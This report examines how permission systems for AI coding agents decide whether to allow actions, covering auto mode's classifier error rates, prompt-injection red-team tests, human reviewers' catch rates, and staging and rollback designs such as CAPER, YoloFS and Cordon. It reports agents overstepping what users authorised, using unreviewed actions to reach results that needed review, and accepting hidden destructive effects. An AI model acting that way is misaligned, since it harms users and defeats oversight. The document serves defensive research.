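The same reasoning undermines a claim in the August announcement. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a session with 26 legitimate actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block if the false-block rate is 0.4%. False blocks alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure, even if its agents had never attempted anything dangerous.

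Whether the second stage is worth using also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,090 false blocks per 100,000 actions but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is worth using as long as a missed dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. In the earlier example of an irreversible deletion, a missed action was 100 times as bad, so the second stage is worth using. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the threshold would drop to about 77 times, and the strict first stage alone would be better for such deletions.

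### Ambiguous tasks and unreviewed actions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 and found a miss rate of 81.0% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for work on running software systems, such as clearing out leftover files. Each request had a clear goal but left open which items it covered, how much else the change might affect, or how risky it was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's response to each with an answer key.

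This figure differs from Anthropic's 17% for two reasons. The first is that auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting the classifier, so the classifier had no chance to block 93 of the 253 actions. Agents sometimes used unreviewed actions to reach a result that would have needed review if they had reached it another way. This raised the miss rate to 92.9% on tasks that involved clearing out leftover files.

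Coverage explains only a small part of the difference, though. The miss rate was still 70.3% on the 160 actions the classifier did examine, so leaving out the unreviewed actions removes only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two studies. Most of the rest probably comes from the tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions a person had already recognised as going too far, whereas Ji and colleagues chose requests whose limits were hard to infer from the wording. Anthropic had already found that its classifier's weak point was judging consent, and this benchmark consists almost entirely of such judgements.

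On the same 160 actions, the classifier blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed (the false-block rate). A block on these tasks was therefore no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The sample was too small to distinguish 30% from 32%, but large enough to show that the classifier did not separate authorised from unauthorised actions well.

The percentages also imply that about 142 of the 253 actions, or 56%, exceeded what the user had authorised. Playtech.ro reports a similar result from another study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs on 2,208 vague requests. When requests are this unclear, agents usually overstep, so a classifier designed to catch rare accidents has to deal with frequent ones.

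Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Both figures can be right, because auto mode's miss rate depends on the workload. If one in five dangerous actions came from tasks like those in the benchmark and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, auto mode would miss about 30% of dangerous actions overall.

Part of the disagreement may also be about what should be blocked. Lim and Neo score overeager behaviour from 1 to 10 on two scales, one for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and one for how serious the consequences of its unauthorised actions were, including whether anyone could undo them. An agent that changes the wrong setting in a test project might score high on the first scale and low on the second. Auto mode's classifier may allow such a change by design because its purpose is narrower, but an answer key based on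 authorisation alone would count that as a miss. This doesn't excuse the misses that involved serious harm, but it is a reason not to read 81.0% as the share of disasters that auto mode would fail to prevent.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic published two tests by outside organisations in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most of its plans. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Anthropic describes the work as a pilot done with Apollo and doesn't say who paid for it.

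Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

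The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic could study in advance, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one missed about 8%, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. But a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes affected the false-block rate.

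Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios 10 times each per model. Each scenario had a prompt injection in material the agent would read. A successful attack would have led to serious harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and optimised the attacks against an older Claude model that isn't in the results.

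| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero successful attacks under auto mode are weak evidence of how well its classifier works, because the attacks almost always failed without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most a couple of attacks left to stop. Anthropic says the test mainly measures the underlying models.

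The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. The percentages correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts when Codex had full access to the computer, and 42 with Auto-review, so the reviewer and the sandbox together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison between companies is less reliable because Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection for both agents and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also changed Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. According to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), an update on 5 August gave Auto-review safer default settings for models with strong hacking abilities.

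Zero successes in 720 attempts does not rule out a low success rate, even for attacks of the same kind. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that rate at about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 cases, and the upper limit would be about 4%. Neither limit applies to other kinds of attack, and a researcher later succeeded against auto mode with a kind that was not in this test set.

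The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

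### Later versions

The March and April results are for auto mode's original classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. By late November 2026, the default classifier was Claude Sonnet 5, and auto mode had become the standard setting for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users of the newest versions can also choose a different model as the classifier. Published results for "auto mode" may therefore describe quite different systems. For example, the comparison in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier.

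Anthropic's servers now review the actions in many sessions. If the server accepts a session for review but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, following the old principle of fail-safe defaults.

The newer classifier may well be more accurate, given Apollo's results and the extra information it receives. But the August announcement didn't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, the figure that matters most to someone whose agent isn't under attack.

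The announcement did include some evidence from real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The model found such harm in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work. The figures also exclude any harm in sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

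Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and auto mode's 17% miss rate supports that advice. At that rate, its approval brings the risk that an irreversible deletion is unauthorised below the earlier limit of 0.1% only if fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 such deletions it checks are unauthorised. That share is almost certainly higher for requests as vague as "clean up old branches", so the classifier's approval isn't enough to justify deleting the eleven branches.

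## When should a person decide, and how reliable is that person?

When a model can't tell whether an action is authorised, most permission systems ask a person. The design by Fleming and colleagues sends uncertain requests to a security officer, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated denials. Asking a person only helps if they are more likely than the model to notice a bad action.

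### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic compared people with its own classifier before making auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

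The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

These counts suggest that also blocking the commands that testers refused would raise the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. If testers could overrule the classifier, the share caught would fall to 13%, because they approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. Testers might have been more careful if they had known that a classifier had objected, but the study didn't test this.

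Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall catch rate, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The study may understate how carefully programmers read commands that threaten their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support a product it sells. Its announcement omits the share of safe commands that each side refused, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

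Using clearly dangerous commands probably favoured the classifier too, because recognising them takes attention and technical knowledge but little insight into what the user wanted. The same product's classifier barely distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.

### Independent studies

People did better in two independent experiments, but they still approved many bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged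 12 requests, half of them harmful. The table gives results for participants who reviewed every request through an ordinary prompt.

| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Part of the gap probably comes from how common the bad requests were, though the people and tasks also differed. Someone who meets a bad request every few minutes has a reason to keep checking. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, as they probably are in ordinary work.

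Yan also tested having a model screen the actions first. The model let 8 of the 18 actions run and escalated the other 10 to participants, including all seven that went beyond what was requested. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In the screened group, 84% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and half let it add $12 of travel insurance. Nobody had asked for either, but a user who approves an extra may want it. In that case her approval authorises the action, whereas a tester who approves a destructive command without reading it hasn't authorised it.

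A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, and participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that ran. Yan did not assign some of the group's later recruits at random, so this comparison is a little less reliable than the others.

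People are even less likely to notice a problem when nobody points to a particular action. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that attackers had compromised. With only a general warning at the start, participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25.0%. Technical experts did no better than other participants, so a more qualified reviewer may not solve the problem.

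### What approval rates can tell us

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic considers this a sign that many people click without reading, but the figure alone doesn't show that. If 1 in 1,000 requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. At that rate, most of the 3% that users reject would be legitimate, and users may reject them because they want the work done another way.

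Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions more often. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

Programmers' own accounts are better evidence of careless approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures may be worse.

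According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users seem to review individual actions less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work.

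Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours the classifier over manual approval. Serious unrequested harm was less than half as common in auto mode, where "serious" meant roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. The gap appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

One weakness is that a model did the grading. If the grader and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, harmful actions would run in auto mode without being counted, making auto mode look safer than it is.

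### When asking is worth the interruption

The basic threshold rule assumed a flawless further check. Suppose instead that the check is a person who catches a share *h* of unauthorised actions and approves every legitimate one. As before, *p* is the probability that the action is unauthorised, *L* the loss if an unauthorised action runs, *B* the value lost by blocking a legitimate one and *c* the cost of asking. The expected cost of asking is then

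*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Allowing costs *pL* and denying costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Comparing these gives two limits:

- asking beats allowing when *p* > *c*/(*hL*);
- denying beats asking when *p* > (*B* − *c*)/(*B* + (1 − *h*)*L*).

The table shows the range of *p* in which asking is the best option, with *B* = 10 and *c* = 1 as in the earlier examples. The loss *L* is 1,000 for the irreversible deletion and 20 for the reversible edit.

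| Reviewer | Bad actions caught (*h*) | Irreversible deletion: ask | Reversible edit: ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawless | 100% | 0.1% to 90% | 5% to 90% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.59% to 1.07% | 29% to 34% |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 0.74% to 1.03% | never |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | never | never |

With the average tester as reviewer, the system should ask about the deletion only when *p* is in a very narrow range, and even then asking hardly helps. At *p* = 0.99%, the expected loss is 9.9 for either allowing or denying and 9.6 for asking. If the tester also refused more than about 3.5% of legitimate deletions, asking would never be the best option.

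The two limits also show how good a reviewer has to be. There is a range in which asking is best only if

*h* > *c*/*B* + *c*/*L*

The reviewer has to catch more than 10.1% of bad actions for the deletion and more than 15% for the edit. Increasing the potential loss *L* barely lowers this requirement, because *c*/*B* stays the same. A weak reviewer therefore doesn't become useful just because the action is dangerous. When *L* is very large and *h* is low, the system should usually deny the action.

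The costs here are invented, and the catch rates come from one study of obvious dangers. A real reviewer could easily be several times better or worse. But a designer who sends every doubtful case to a person assumes that *h* is high, and should measure *h* by occasionally inserting a harmless test request, as Anthropic did.

### How often organisations skip the sign-off

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security article, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work, and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

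The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor. It quotes only one expert, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, who recommends the kind of access limits that security companies sell. The 70% figure doesn't measure how risky the newly permitted actions are.

An earlier survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests that most organisations still involve people in riskier decisions. In the survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier ones, 24% involve a person in most tasks and 13% run agents fully autonomously. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38% require human approval and only 11% block the action automatically. The threshold rule suggests that automatic blocking is often better than human approval here, because an action outside the agent's scope is more likely to be unauthorised. The system should deny such an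 action unless the reviewer is very good.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Reducing the number of prompts should help reviewers stay alert, but the early-session figure of 17% shows that it isn't enough. The decision must also be one a person can make well. A programmer can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood her, but this is much harder to judge from the tenth command in a series.

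Some agents, including the coding agent Devin, ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But a plan can be as vague as the request. The plan "delete stale branches" would not help the user spot a misunderstanding of her request to "clean up old branches." The plan would have to name the eleven branches and say they are on the server. The system would also have to check that the agent's later actions match what she approved.

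Long tasks may need more than one such decision. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled where to place confirmations to minimise total time. Each confirmation takes time, but checking later means redoing more work if there was an early mistake. In their experiment, 48 people corrected agents' mistakes either at intermediate points or only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Because the model is about saving time on ordinary errors, a system that can take irreversible actions should also ask for confirmation just before each one.

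### What the request should show

A typical approval prompt shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

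Hossain and colleagues measured how much extra information improves people's decisions. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the final request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

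Each of four groups had 20 people and used a different prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

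Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but with so few participants, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

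The better prompt takes about twice as long to read as the short description, and people who see it refuse more legitimate requests. Even with both drawbacks included, it widens the range in which asking about the irreversible deletion is best, from 0.4–1.5% to 0.5–2.6%. This is still much narrower than the flawless reviewer's range of 0.1–90%.

A system that escalates an action should probably explain why. The prompts in Yan's study described each action neutrally, so participants couldn't tell why the model had escalated it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when their monitoring software lacks evidence, it should send the case to a person and state what is missing. For the branches, the prompt could read, "You didn't mention the server. These eleven branches are on it." The user can answer that from memory, without technical analysis.

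Such an explanation can mislead people if it is wrong, so Hossain and colleagues build it from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account, and link each claim to the supporting evidence. They gave participants only correct explanations, so nobody yet knows how often people would notice a false one.

Users also need more options than yes or no. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A user who rejects a deletion command should be able to specify whether the agent should try a safer command or leave the server alone. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

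### Confirmations the agent can't produce

An approval is worthless if the agent can click the approve button itself. Biometric Update recommends that riskier requests require something only a person can supply. This could be a passkey, a login credential that works only when the user unlocks her own device, or a biometric check that a live person is present. The record should state what the user saw, and her approval should cover only that.

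This shows that a person responded, but she may have tapped without reading. It also slows each request, so it suits a few serious decisions better than many small ones. The system must then run exactly the action she approved. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that he had approved an action and the agent had done something different from what he expected.

For the eleven branches, the user is the right person to ask, because only she knows whether she meant to include the server. Suppose there is a 30% chance she didn't. If nobody could restore the branches, so that *L* is 1,000, asking beats denying only if she would catch more than 98% of mistakes. A prompt that shows a raw delete command almost certainly won't get her to catch that many. A question that lists the branches and offers "laptop only" or "laptop and server" might, although none of these studies tested one. If the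 branches are easy to restore and *L* is only 20, asking is the best option if she catches more than 17% of mistakes.

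## Can the check wait until the effects are visible?

Neither a classifier nor a user can judge a command well if its text doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* describes an agent that runs "make clean && make", a standard way to delete old build files and recompile a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called a Makefile, so the same command removes the build folder in one project and the source code and the project's whole history in another.

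The system can instead run the command before deciding, as long as it can still discard the results. Database engineers call this a transaction, meaning a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to a whole agent task, which takes effect only if it meets set conditions. For a single command, the system

1. saves the current state;
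2. runs the command in isolation and holds back its output;
3. lists what changed;
4. compares the changes with the user's request;
5. commits the changes (makes them permanent) or rolls back to the saved state.

### CAPER

*Shall We Approve?* presents CAPER, a system that does this for every shell command. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and CAPER switches off the container's network connection. CAPER records the command's requests to the operating system as it runs, then condenses them into an "effects report". The report lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, its attempts to reach the network, and any passwords or other protected data it read. For small text files, the report also includes the changed lines. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw recording.

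A separate language model, the approver, reads the report along with the user's task, the conversation and the command. If it allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the saved state and gives the agent only the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way.

CAPER's developers tested it on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 programming tasks that could lead an agent to cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Some contain planted instructions, some invite mistakes, and in others the user asks for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file the request doesn't mention. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so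 blocking the command there is always a mistake.

The agent in every row of the table was GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each system attempted each task once.

| Approval system | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
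| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (safety model) | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (safety model) | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS, reimplemented | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode, with a substituted classifier | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
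| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode row comes from a test of the official Claude Code program with its own rules and prompt, but with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna replacing Anthropic's model as the classifier, so it does not measure the product Anthropic ships. The comparison with CAPER is still informative because CAPER's approver was also gpt-5.6-luna. When CAPER replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, though the confidence intervals on SABER overlap slightly.

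The reproduced auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands on YoloFS-Ext and 3.9% of the matching commands in the safe versions. The two versions differed only in code that auto mode didn't receive, so it could hardly have done better than chance. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe ones.

Further tests with CAPER's approver suggest that observation mainly reduces needless blocks. Without the effects report, the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When a model read the files involved and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked fewer of them, 1.0%, only when the report contained observed effects. Observation also added little delay, since the approver took about 3 seconds per command with or without the report, and the isolated run added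 about half a second to an allowed command.

CAPER blocked one safe twin in 102, which is compatible with a true false-block rate from 0.2% to 5.3%, so the test can't show whether CAPER would interrupt ordinary work more often than auto mode's published 0.4%. The test also counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. On SABER, which has no safe twins, CAPER blocked 23.7% of all commands, and nobody knows how many of the blocked commands were legitimate.

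The developers also corrected SABER's scoring after finding that it marked some harmless runs as harmful. CAPER led even under the original scoring, with a harm rate of 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next best existing system.

CAPER was no better than the reproduced auto mode at preventing data destruction on SABER. Harm occurred in 14.3% of those tasks with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. One likely reason is that an effects report can show that a command deletes a table, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. In the earlier case of the deleted password backup, the approver would still have to work out what "tidy" covered.

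The benchmarks also don't include an attacker who knows about CAPER. A malicious program might do nothing harmful in the trial run and cause damage later, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless.

### YoloFS lets the agent undo its own changes

CAPER's developers based YoloFS-Ext on tasks from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which presents a filesystem called YoloFS. YoloFS keeps every change the agent makes in a separate staging area, so the user's real files stay unchanged. After each command, the agent sees a summary of the files that changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. The agent can't commit changes itself, so at the end the user reviews those that remain and decides whether to commit them.

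The user can also set rules for particular files or folders, such as forbidding changes or requiring her permission for any access. These rules matter most for sensitive reads, because reading a password can't be undone. If a command tries to open the user's login key, for example, YoloFS pauses the command and asks her.

The developers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The original was still safe until the user committed the changes. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rate was about the same (99%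 and 98%).

The version in *Shall We Approve?* did worse. It blocked nothing, and the test scored the files as they were before any user review. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agent had the evidence but was judging its own action, and models tend to judge their own actions leniently.

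A final review by the user would improve the result, but she would have to catch 28 of the 36 harmful outcomes (78%) to match CAPER. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 76% of harmful requests when shown the most informative prompt, so catching 78% is possible with a very clear summary but unlikely with a long list of changed files.

### Effects that cannot be staged

Rollback works only on things the system controls. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems they reach. A recipient may read an email within seconds, and a leaked password stays leaked even if the agent deletes its copy. A call to another company's system may set off actions there that nobody on the user's side can observe. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

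But the system can delay some of these effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing actions in an "outbox" until the system has checked the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the record of where the summary came from shows that the message may reveal the key. The system can cancel the message because it is still in the outbox.

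An unprotected agent released a harmful effect in all 45 test tasks. Versions of existing defences prevented this in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so it could miss other kinds more often.

An outbox can't hold a call whose reply the agent needs for its next step, such as a request to reserve the last seat on a flight. The system has to decide whether to allow such a call before making it.

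Once an effect is visible, the best remaining option is often compensation, a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Designs differ on whether compensation needs its own authorisation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as permission to compensate for it later. *Agent libOS* (2026) would require separate authorisation. Separate authorisation seems safer when compensation moves money, since a refund can itself go to the wrong person.

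These effects need the strictest check beforehand because they can cause the full loss *L* as soon as they happen. If a staged change is wrong and the later check catches it, the system loses about a second restoring the old files. A wrong payment can't be reversed this way, so a payment with as much at stake as the earlier irreversible deletion needs the same 0.1% limit.

The eleven branches are on a shared server, so a trial run in a copy of the user's laptop would show only an attempt to contact the server. The system could hold the deletion in an outbox while it asks her. It could also save the contents of each branch first, which would make the deletion recoverable and reduce *L*, though a colleague might still lose an afternoon looking for his missing branch.

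### What the record must hold

An auditor can't check a model's decision just by running it again, because the model may answer differently the second time. Participants in a workshop run by NIST raised the same problem for investigators trying to reproduce an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The record therefore has to preserve what the model received and how it answered. For the branches, it might look like this:

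| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Request | "Clean up old branches"; the exact delete command; the user and the agent |
| Evidence seen | The conversation; the eleven names; who last changed each branch |
| Score | 30% chance that the deletion is unauthorised |
| Threshold | Allow below 0.1%; otherwise ask |
| Model version | The classifier's version and the version of its instructions |
| Outcome | Asked the user; she answered "laptop only"; no deletion |

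Without the evidence, an auditor can't tell whether the model misjudged the facts or never had them. The score and threshold show whether a different threshold would have prevented the mistake. The model version matters because error rates measured on one version may not hold for the next.

Some designs already keep parts of this record. YoloFS logs each access it blocked or prompted about, with the result, and every change to the access rules. Cordon requires a lasting record of each approval, decision to commit and recovery. CAPER's approver gives a confidence level and a reason with its answer, and the effects report shows how much it left out.

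### Turning records into error rates

An organisation can estimate its own error rates by having people review a random sample of past decisions. Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 actions in a month, and the reviewers find the following:

| Decision | Actions | Reviewed | Should have been blocked | Estimated total that should have been blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowed | 99,500 | 2,000 | 2 | about 100 |
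| Blocked | 500 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The classifier let through an estimated 50% of the roughly 200 actions it should have blocked. It also wrongly blocked about 400 of roughly 99,800 legitimate actions, or 0.4%.

The estimated miss rate is very uncertain because it depends on only two bad actions in the sample of 2,000. The 95% confidence interval for that count gives a miss rate from about 11% to 78%, even if the figure for blocked actions is exact. Next month's reviews can be added to this sample as long as the model, its instructions and the kind of work stay the same.

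Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on actions that scored just below the threshold, but they then have to weight what they find. If they review one in ten of the borderline actions and one in a hundred of the rest, each bad action they find represents 10 if it was borderline and 100 if it wasn't. The record therefore also needs to include each action's chance of being reviewed. The low-scoring actions still need some review, since a classifier may make its worst mistakes with high confidence.

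Blocked actions bias the estimate if nobody reviews them. They never ran, so nobody can tell from the logs whether they would have done harm. If the organisation assumes that all 500 blocks were right, the estimated miss rate falls from 50% to 17% (100 of 600) and the estimated false-block rate falls to zero, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Retraining the classifier on outcomes alone can make some of its errors permanent. If it wrongly gives a harmless kind of action a high risk score, the system blocks every example and never collects the evidence that would correct the score.

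Reviewers can often find out whether a block was a mistake. They can ask the user whether she had wanted the action, which tells them if it was authorised. They can also run the action in an isolated copy of the environment to see what it would have done, then discard the result. The system could also let through a small random share of the actions it would otherwise block, if they are easy to reverse. It shouldn't do this with payments or messages, so estimates of the false-block rate for those will depend more on reviewers' judgement.

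The outcomes of allowed actions aren't fully visible either. YoloFS's developers studied reports of damaged or leaked files. In the reports where the user's awareness was known, about 10% of users noticed the problem only later and 8% hadn't noticed it at all, so the absence of a complaint is poor evidence that an action was right.

### What NIST asks for

In February 2026, NIST released *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for public comment that set no requirements. NIST asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. It also proposed tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, to support decisions about risk.

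In August, NIST published a post that drew on the comments. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warned that relying too heavily on human approval can weaken accountability, because people who face constant requests may approve them by reflex. A log entry that reads "approved by user" may then be very weak evidence of what the user meant to allow.

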